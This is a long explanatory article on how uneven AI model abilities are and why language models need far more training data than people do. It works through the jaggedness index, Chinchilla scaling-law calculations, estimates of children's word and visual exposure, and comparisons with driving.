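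How far this extends is unknown. Zeng's and Xi's teams trained only models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and frontier models have much more pretraining to build on. Patel calls it an open empirical question whether spending a trillion dollars on environments would give companies a fully general system. His evidence that it would not is a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may do worse on long inputs if they were trained on short ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

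One Useful Thing's review offers an encouraging case for the other side. Its author, who teaches entrepreneurship, told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, and designed a service that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. He would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan. But he stopped the experiment before the business opened, so it tested planning, for which training data is plentiful, but not the months of dealing with customers that Patel had in mind.

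### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, though the observation is much older than the word. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning was easier for computers than basic perception, the reverse of what people would expect.

The word "jagged" has two origins. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" because AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Metz credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, who used it on social media in 2024. Karpathy wrote that a person's abilities tend to rise together from birth to adulthood, while a model can do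 some things extremely well and fail catastrophically at others.

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that this difference makes a model's success on one problem a poorer guide to the next than a person's would be. People's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar ones, so an employer can learn a lot from a short test. With a model, a small change in wording may be enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

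### The jaggedness index

In January 2026, Meredith Ringel Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to quantify jaggedness. Morris, the lead author, also worked on "Levels of AGI", but this proposal aims to measure how much a model's abilities differ from one another rather than how high they are overall.

The method begins by comparing the model with people on each task. If *x* is the model's score, *μ* the human average and *σ* the standard deviation of human scores, then

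*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

gives the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person. A few hugely superhuman scores could swamp everything else, so the method cuts *z* off at a limit *C*. If *C* is 3, any value above 3 counts as 3 and any value below −3 counts as −3. The list of clipped scores is the model's jaggedness profile.

The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of that profile:

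*J* = √( average of (*z* − *z̄*)² )

where *z̄* is the model's average clipped score. A model that is equally far above people at everything has a *J* of 0, and so does one that is equally far below. With *C* at 3, the highest possible value is 3, for a model at the upper limit on half the tasks and the lower limit on the rest. People have uneven skills too, but the method treats the human pattern as smooth by definition.

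Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME is a 15-question mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro: score | Gemini 2.5 Pro: *z* | Gemini 3 Pro: score | Gemini 3 Pro: *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

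For Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score, *z* is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, which puts it in about the top 3% of the human comparison group. Its puzzle score puts it in about the bottom 16%. The two *z* values average 0.49 and each lies about 1.5 from that average, so *J* is about 1.50. With two tasks, *J* is always half the distance between the two *z* values. For Gemini 3 Pro, that is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. The newer model is better at both tests, and it is less jagged because it improved more at the puzzles.

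The example shows how to do the calculation but is weak evidence of how jagged either model is. Two tasks cannot represent everything a model does, and Morris and colleagues leave measuring real models to later research. The mathematics score also compares the model with people who enter a demanding contest, while the puzzle score uses a more ordinary human average. Against ordinary adults, the mathematics scores would probably reach the limit of 3, and *J* would then be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one.

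Test ceilings cause another problem. A model with full marks on both tests would have *z* values of 2.50 and 1.57, which gives a *J* of 0.47. The index would therefore fall as models approached full marks, even if they remained just as uneven on harder tasks. Clipping has a similar effect because it hides any difference between a model slightly beyond the limit and one far beyond it.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. Morris and colleagues suggest three possible lists, based on cognitive abilities, practical skills or the jobs that people give to AI, and the same model could look even on one list and uneven on another. All three need a human baseline, so a useful task that nobody can do drops out of the comparison because it has no *μ* or *σ*. Goldfeder and colleagues, who reject human ability as the standard for AI, would see this as a serious omission. It matters less for predicting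 where a model will surprise its users, because users' expectations come from experience with people.

### Scores on ten human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, had already scored models across a wider range of abilities. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over a century by looking for groups of tests where people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to a total AGI score.

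| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

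The total score more than doubled in two years. Reasoning gained the most, followed by mathematics and auditory processing, while the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. Developers can work around that gap by putting long documents into the prompt or connecting a search tool, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this can make a model look more general than it is.

A score of 100% means a model matches a highly proficient adult, so the scale does not measure skill above that level. A model that can barely do school calculus might get the same 10 points for mathematics as one that has proved new theorems. The jaggedness index does measure superhuman skill, up to its limit, but Hendrycks's table is more useful for finding which skills a model lacks.

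A single total score can hide a severe weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% but cannot store memories, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the simple average with one that penalises imbalance. GPT-5 gets about 24% on that kind of measure. The score depends on how heavily one chooses to penalise weak abilities, so it is no more objective than the higher simple average.

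The borrowed categories group skills that go together in people, but a model may have some of the skills in a group without the others. According to The Yale Review, human tests also assume that the test-taker has not memorised much of the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions or using similar new ones to guard against memorisation.

The official page for *A Definition of AGI* still gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which newer models have long since overtaken. Google DeepMind has a plan for more systematic measurement, based on a taxonomy by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) that also has ten abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes testing models on unpublished tasks for each ability, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and finding where each model falls in the range of human scores. The human results would provide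 the averages and standard deviations required to calculate the jaggedness index.

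## How much data models and people learn from

Hendrycks's table and the jaggedness index both measure what a model can do, regardless of how much data it was trained on. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, the amount of training data matters as much as the score. Language data is fairly easy to count, and a leading model trains on roughly 100,000 times as many words as a person encounters by age 18. The comparison is much less certain once it includes what people see, hear and touch.

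### Words heard and read

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Someone who is awake for 15 hours a day would then have met

2,000 × 15 × 365 × 18 ≈ 197 million words

by the age of 18, or roughly 200 million.

The hourly figure is the weakest part of this sum, but researchers have measured it for young children. The child wears a small recorder all day, and software estimates how many adult words the recorder picks up, including those spoken to other people. In recordings from 329 families in the Denver area, children under four were within earshot of about 12,300 adult words in 12 hours, or about 1,000 an hour. After the first few months of life, the number did not rise with age. The 84 two-year-olds in *Growing Up in a Digital World* heard an average of 17,267 adult words a day, but one heard only 4,228 and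 another 34,418. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* reviewed 13 studies of home recordings and found averages between 972 and 2,729 words an hour.

So 2,000 words an hour is probably too high for a typical toddler. At the Denver rate, 18 years would add up to only about 81 million words. But that count leaves out other children's speech, television, anything said beyond twelve hours a day, and the reading people do once they are older than toddlers.

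The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child hears between about 100,000 and a million words a month. The upper figure makes 60 million words by age five and over 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, so a keen reader might reach 400 million by 20. The lower figure makes 6 million words by age five and, in Frank's rounding, 30 million by 20 without any reading. Frank's later paper, *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), uses the same monthly range and puts the upper bound at 30 to 40 million words by age three.

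Other estimates fall inside these limits. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites a figure of about 350 million words for a college-aged person. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, uses a round figure of 100 million words by age 13, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025). That is about 1,400 words per waking hour, between the Denver measurement and Patel's assumption. BabyLM's smaller set has 10 million words, which *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) equates with the first two to five years of life.

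### Words in a training set

Developers measure training data in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word in English. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Most newer models with downloadable weights were trained on more. ForkLog (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 models on over 32 trillion tokens. An article on the Hugging Face website, *GLM-5*, gives 28.5 trillion for the model of that name, up from 23 trillion for its predecessor. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion.

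| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Words (trillions, approximate) | Times a 13-year-old's 100 million | Times an 18-year-old's 200 million | Times a keen reader's 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 15 | 11 | 110,000 | 56,000 | 28,000 |
| Qwen 3 (2025) | 36 | 27 | 270,000 | 140,000 | 68,000 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 28.5 | 21 | 210,000 | 110,000 | 53,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 (2026) | over 32 | over 24 | 240,000 | 120,000 | 60,000 |

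The Transmitter calculates that a baby would have to hear more than 2,000 words a second, day and night, until age 13 to match a training set of one trillion words. Matching Qwen 3's training set would require about 66,000 words a second.

In 2023, Frank estimated that language models learn from three to five orders of magnitude (1,000 to 100,000 times) more language than people do. He compared people with GPT-3, which he put at 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained on about a trillion. Qwen 3's training set is about 70 times the size of GPT-3's, so the gap is now nearly five orders of magnitude even for a keen reader.

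Developers of the leading closed models keep the amount of training data secret, so only estimates are available. Patel suggests tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference from people "close to a million fold". Given his figure of 200 million tokens for a person, a millionfold difference would require 200 trillion. A model trained on 20 trillion would have learned from 100,000 times as many tokens as a person.

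### What a child sees

Children also learn by looking, and LeCun (2024) argues in *Objective-Driven AI* that counting this visual data reverses the comparison. He estimated how much data reaches a child's brain through the eyes by the age of four, assuming 16,000 waking hours (57.6 million seconds) and 2 million optic nerve fibres that each carry about 10 bytes a second.

57.6 million × 2 million × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes

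Yann LeCun estimated that a child takes in 1,150 terabytes (trillions of bytes) of data by age four. For the model, he assumed 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through that much text. By LeCun's count, a child takes in more data than that in about 300 waking hours, and the four-year total is over 50 times as large. In an interview recorded in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he concluded that people get far more information through their senses than through language.

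The figure of 10 bytes a second is much too high. Discover's *The information entering our brains dwarfs the amount coming out* gets a similar figure, about 100 bits, by assuming that a nerve cell fires 50 times a second and that each pulse carries two bits, but 50 pulses a second is a top speed. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) showed films of natural motion to guinea pig retinas and recorded from the ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. The main types fired between three and eight times a second on average and carried 6 to 13 bits a second. A human retina has about a million of these cells, so it would send roughly 10 million bits a second if human cells behave the same way and each sends different information. Neighbouring cells partly repeat one another, so the real total is probably lower.

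Using 10 bits per fibre instead of 10 bytes cuts LeCun's total to an eighth. His figure also counts both eyes in full, although they see mostly the same scene. Together they may supply only about 1.2 times the information of one eye, equivalent to 1.2 million fibres. The amount of text used to train language models has also grown since 2024.

| Calculation | Bits per second per fibre | Fibres (millions) | Vision by age four (terabytes) | Text (terabytes) | Vision ÷ text |
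|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's, 2024 | 80 | 2 | 1,150 | 20 | 58 |
| With Koch's rate | 10 | 2 | 144 | 20 | 7 |
| Also allowing for overlap between the eyes | 10 | 1.2 | 86 | 20 | 4 |
| Also using Qwen 3's training text | 10 | 1.2 | 86 | 72 | 1.2 |

So a four-year-old's lead over the model almost disappears. LeCun's own figures for the two have also moved closer together. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that in a 2026 talk he put a child's vision by age four and all the text on the internet at about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes each, or 100 terabytes.

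Two bytes per token is a measure of storage space, whereas Koch and colleagues measured information. Much of any text is predictable from what came before, so a token may carry only about 4 bits of information rather than 16. At 4 bits per token, Qwen 3's training text contains 18 terabytes of information, and the four-year-old has taken in almost five times as much. By age 12, after about 200 million waking seconds, the ratio is about 17 to one. But a child's view is repetitive too, so someone who looks at the same kitchen every morning learns less from it each time, and the retinal measurements don't allow for that.

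### People who cannot see or hear

Patel argues that the volume of visual data does not explain why people need so few words, because people born blind have the same general intelligence as anyone else, though they may lack skills that depend on sight. He makes the same argument about deaf people and adds that those who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

The added claim about deaf people is doubtful, because signed conversation is also language, and a deaf child in a signing family is exposed to it all day. Frank's lower bound is better evidence for the point, because children who hear a tenth as much speech as others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

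A defender of the sensory explanation can reply that a blind child lacks visual data but still hears, touches, smells and tastes things and moves among them. By the time the child learns the word "cup", they have held one and drunk from it, whereas a model trained only on text has to work out what a cup is from other words. On this account, a modest amount of physical experience could provide most of the benefit, and the extra terabytes from the eyes would add little.

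People who are both deaf and blind are a harder test. Helen Keller learned language through touch and went on to earn a university degree. But she could see and hear until she was 19 months old, so her case can't show what a person could learn without ever seeing or hearing. It is also unclear how much data blindness removes. Estimates of how much data the other senses carry range from under 1% of the total to about as much as vision.

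Blind people can become doctors or programmers without most of the visual data that sighted people receive, so the number of terabytes is a poor measure of what the senses contribute. This undermines LeCun's comparison of bytes, but not the broader idea that people learn language more easily because they already know something about the world.

### Units that do and do not match

The closest comparison is between the words people encounter and the tokens models are trained on. Converting between them is rough, especially for computer code and languages other than English, but an error of a factor of two or three hardly matters when the gap is a factor of 100,000. It is harder to justify treating a word as equally informative to a person and a model. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* cautions that people meet language in a rich context,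 while a text model gets only the text. Some of the model's extra reading also went toward knowledge that no single person has, such as the tax law of many countries and the grammar of dozens of languages.

Bits of visual data are a far less reliable measure, because the total depends on where one counts them. According to *The restless brain*, about 10<sup>10</sup> bits a second land on the retina, 10<sup>6</sup> leave it, and 10<sup>4</sup> reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the speed of human thought at about 10 bits a second. It bases this on the game Twenty Questions, in which twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one of about a million things, and a player needs only a few seconds to think of one. Over all the hours a four-year-old has been awake, the highest of these rates adds up to 72,000 terabytes, a thousand times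 the size of Qwen 3's training text, and the lowest adds up to 72 megabytes, a millionth of its size.

Converting vision into tokens doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on the format an engineer chooses. Patel estimates that all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would mean Qwen 3 was trained on about 100 to several thousand times as many. But a system that used 1,000 tokens per image and took in 30 images a second would reach about 11 trillion tokens in a person's waking hours over the same period.

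LeCun's comparison is also between a child who sees and a model that only reads, but many current models process both images and text. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, according to its technical report, as quoted in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026).

Video is more naturally measured in hours than in bytes. V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system built on LeCun's own proposal for learning by observation, was trained on over a million hours of video, according to its abstract, which is quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. That is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake and 10 times as long as an 18-year-old has. The hours aren't equivalent, though, because a child can pick up a toy, drop it and look to see where it went, while V-JEPA 2 was trained almost entirely on other people's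 recordings.

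## Why models need more data than people

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a leading model trains on roughly 100,000 times as many words as a person encounters by age 18. The networks may be too small, people may bring more knowledge to each new task, evolution may have prepared the brain to learn, or current training methods may be poor. Size is the easiest to test because its effect follows a formula.

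### How much data a larger network saves

Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given loss. To measure this, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The resulting formula is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team built using its findings:

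*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>

*L* is the loss after training, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data.

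In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this law to argue that size can't explain the gap. He asks how much less data an infinitely large model would need to reach the same loss.

1. The starting model is compute-optimal, meaning that its developers divided a fixed amount of computing between size and data in the best way. Computing is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so adding 1% to *N* and taking 1% from *D* leaves it unchanged. This lowers the size penalty by about *a*% and raises the data penalty by about *b*%. At the best division the two changes cancel, so *a* × *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> = *b* × *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>.
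2. The size penalty is therefore *b*/*a* times the data penalty, and the two together come to (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>.
3. An infinitely large model has no size penalty. If it trains on *D*′ tokens, its only penalty is *B*/*D*′<sup>*b*</sup>. Setting this equal to the total in step 2 gives

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + *b*/*a*)<sup>1/*b*</sup>

With the published values of 0.34 for *a* and 0.28 for *b*, the factor is 1.82<sup>3.57</sup>, or about 8.5. Patel rounds it to 10.

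The published values were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 245 of the results from the colours and positions of dots in one of the original paper's figures, and refitted the law. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published constants less accurate still. The corrected values are 0.3478 and 0.3658, which lower the factor to 7.1. The corrected formula agrees with the original paper's main advice of about 20 tokens per parameter, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed.

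Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion training tokens. Under the corrected law, its loss includes a size penalty of 0.081 and a data penalty of 0.075. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so it could match Chinchilla with a data penalty of 0.156. That would take about 190 billion tokens, almost 1,000 times Patel's figure of 200 million words for a person. With only 200 million tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 3.7, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. It would typically give the correct next token about a 2% chance, compared with about 14% for Chinchilla.

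The law also assumes that model size and data affect loss separately. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that this assumption causes errors when a model is very large or very small for its data. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a power, *k*, before adding *E*. Two models with the same loss still have the same sum of penalties, so *k* doesn't change the formula for the saving.

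| Fit | *a* | *b* | Data saved by an infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla law | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, on another team's 404 runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, on their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

All these fits come from models with far fewer parameters per word of training data than a brain has. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections counts as a parameter, a person who has been exposed to 200 million words has 500,000 parameters per word. The Chinchilla runs with the most parameters per token had only a few, and some of them did much worse than other models trained with a similar amount of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded the five worst from their fit.

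The constants are also less certain than they look. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard method. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computing in the data, the estimates of how much computing a model would need to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. So 7.1 is only a rough estimate for a network the size of a brain.

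Still, the constants would have to be very different to close the gap. If *a* and *b* were equal, the saving would be 2<sup>1/*b*</sup>, so a thousandfold saving would require a *b* of about 0.1, and a 100,000-fold saving about 0.06. The values in the table are all at least 0.28.

### Tests with very little data

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained large models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted, learning details of the training text that did not help with new text. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, solved the problem. The best value for the larger models was over 30 times the usual one.

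With this change, loss kept falling up to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times as many as the Chinchilla scaling rule gives for so little text. But the curve was nearly flat by then. The fitted loss for an infinitely large model was 3.43, only about 0.04 below that of the largest model trained.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked better than making one model larger. The team estimated that, with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, this method would match the ordinary method with 5.17 times less data. This comparison differs from Patel's, but the saving is also less than ten times.

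Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained a language model on 100 million tokens, about as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered. Their method goes through the text hundreds of times and saves many versions of the model along the way. Each later version also learns from the predictions of the one before it, and the final system combines these versions. A standard model would have needed about 12.9 times as much text to reach the combined system's loss, and about 16 times as much to match its accuracy on three simple question-answering tests.

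Most of this gain comes from using the same text more thoroughly. Simply repeating it stops helping far sooner. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, but that the gains shrink rapidly after that.

### What the brain's connections add

Patel estimates that the largest current models have about 5 trillion parameters, a twentieth of the brain's 100 trillion connections. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger would cut the data it needs to about a quarter. A connection in the brain may be equivalent to more than one parameter, but this hardly matters, because even a model with infinitely many parameters would still need about a seventh of the data.

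The extra connections could matter more if the brain learns differently from AI models. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that the brain is a vastly oversized network that learns from a small, varied set of experiences in very large steps. On this theory, the network would do badly for a long time and memorise little, but eventually reach a solution that works well in new situations. Gwern rates the theory "unlikely" but proposes testing it on models with trillions of parameters.

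Gwern also points out that people can lose a lot of brain tissue early in life, even a whole hemisphere, and still develop surprisingly well. The number of connections alone is therefore a poor explanation of how people learn from so little data.

### What people know before they start

People also have an advantage because they rarely face a completely unfamiliar task. To measure this advantage, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple platform game in which the player must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They gave no instructions beyond the controls and a request to finish quickly. They then made versions of the game that looked different and lacked familiar cues but kept the same layout and rules. A different group of 120 people played each version.

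| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder also looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
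| All these cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly all players went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 did. With all the cues hidden, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning agent, using a smaller game because the main one was too hard for it. The agent needed about 4 million actions to finish, and that number did not change significantly when the researchers hid what objects were or where they were. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 after the researchers changed its appearance. The change reduced the gap between the agent and people from about 1,300 times to 600, so familiar cues explain only part of it. Even if people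 had slowed down elevenfold, as they did in the larger game, the agent would still have needed more than 100 times as many actions.

But these players still had some prior knowledge. They knew that things fall, that an arrow key moves a character and that a game has a goal. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found the game extremely hard themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. The experiment can't show how fast a person would learn with no prior knowledge, because everyone has some.

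Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her. This ended the game before they found the hidden rewards nearby. A program moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### What evolution could have supplied

Some of this knowledge appears early. By two months, babies expect objects to move as connected wholes, and by three to five months they group things by similarity. One explanation is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, so a child has much less to learn from experience.

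Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold the result. The genome has roughly 3 billion letters, each of which needs only two bits because there are four possible letters, so its total size is about 750 megabytes. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes counts a whole byte per letter. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes at one byte each, over 6,000 times as much as the genome. The genome has about one bit for every 17,000 connections in the brain, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. It cannot list the strength of each connection, so people must learn most of these strengths during their lives.

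Evolution could still have supplied a good way of learning, because a learning method takes far less space than the knowledge it produces. A program for training a neural network may be only a few hundred lines long, even if the trained parameters fill terabytes. Patel accepts this and suggests that evolution found the right loss functions and hyperparameters. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions were the more important discovery. They would determine what the brain tries to predict or achieve, for example by making pain unpleasant and new things interesting.

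Dubey and colleagues give an example of how much a small design change can help. A standard reinforcement learning method did not come close to finishing their smaller game in 10 million steps, because the only reward came at the end. Once they added a reward for curiosity, the agent finished in about 4 million steps.

The other example concerns visual similarity. The agent used a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of parameters to every part of the picture, so it tends to treat things that look alike in the same way. The agent took nearly twice as long when the researchers gave every platform and ladder a different appearance, the only change of appearance that slowed it significantly. Its designers had stored no facts about ladders, but they had built in the useful assumption that things that look alike behave alike.

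These examples show that the explanation is possible, but not how much of the human advantage it accounts for. Gwern doubts that the human brain has any special design, because people are genetically very close to other primates and the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. But this only argues against a design unique to people, since other animals may have the same efficient way of learning.

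Children can also choose what to learn about, while a language model in pretraining gets the text its developers selected. Choosing could in theory save an enormous amount of data, since a learner who asks the right question can rule out many possibilities at once. Gwern is sceptical because children's choices don't look efficient. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and as a child Gwern spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit to hear the sound effect.

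### Learning to drive

Driving is a popular example of the gap, and several of these causes affect it. Patel says a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 600 miles. By 2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system.

A fairer comparison includes the teenager's earlier life, when they learned how objects move, what pedestrians tend to do and how to steer a bicycle. Sixteen years at 15 waking hours a day is about 88,000 hours.

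| | Hours of driving | Times a learner's 20 hours | Times 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 | 76 |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million | 3,800 |

Patel says that even with those 16 years included, the person uses at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data. Tesla's total is consistent with that ratio, but Waymo's road miles aren't. Neither total measures training data well. Fleets collect many uneventful miles that may never be used for training, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Most of a teenager's 88,000 hours also have little to do with driving.

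Model size also matters more here than it did for Chinchilla, because the model has to run on a computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times that many connections.

A small model can partly make up for its size with more data, but the amount of extra data needed becomes very large. Developers of small language models now use as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter, according to Kim and colleagues, or 16 trillion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, such a model's size penalty is 5.6 times its data penalty, so an infinitely large model could match it with 6.6<sup>2.73</sup>, or about 175, times less data. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the law, and the constants would be different for driving. But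 it suggests that small model size could explain a large part of the data gap with people in driving, even though size explains little of the gap for the largest language models.

Byrnes agrees that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of lessons with a fleet's total is unfair, but he argues that no known algorithm could learn the way a teenager does even with equal experience. He says that if a general learning program could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then become a good driver with 30 hours of practice, companies would have taken that approach, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

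The LessWrong essay that estimated AlphaStar's playing time argued against the idea that it would be easier, partly because the resulting model would be too big for a car. The essay gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer. The 60% figure is a guess about an untried system, and two years is much more driving than a learner gets. The essay also acknowledged that some algorithmic ideas are still missing.

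Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended tasks with such machines. The robot's motors and joints are the same in both cases, so the difference lies in what controls it. But the person has also spent a lifetime using their hands, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from a better learning method and how much from better preparation.

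### Three readings of the gap

Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". He is right that adding parameters to current models would not be enough, unless the scaling law fails badly at larger sizes. But training methods can change the curve. When Kim and colleagues used stronger weight decay, the penalty for small size shrank much faster as models grew, with an exponent of 1.02 instead of Chinchilla's 0.34. A different curve could therefore come from a better training method, a better starting point or something nobody has discovered, and Patel's calculation does not show which.

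The law also predicts only loss, which is a poor way to compare models with people. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do. Yet people are much better than GPT-2 at most tasks. The law can show how much data a model could save at the same loss, but not how much it would need to think like a person, because a person does not correspond to any point on the curve.

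Patel's better evidence comes from training after pretraining. Developers still buy work from hundreds of experts for each skill they want to add to a trained model, while an educated person does not need 100 teachers to learn another programming language. The model already has an enormous amount of background knowledge by then, so a lack of preparation is a weaker explanation for how much data it needs. However, some of that data may make the model reliable rather than teach it the basics, and models can pick up some new tasks from a few examples in a prompt.

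Byrnes thinks the brain uses a major algorithm that researchers have not found, probably a form of reinforcement learning in which the learner builds a model of the world and plans with it. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system with human-level intelligence from scratch, though he bases this mainly on estimates of how much computing the brain does. He also points to differences between brains and language models. The brain keeps learning throughout life, for example, and its circuits look nothing like a language model's layers.

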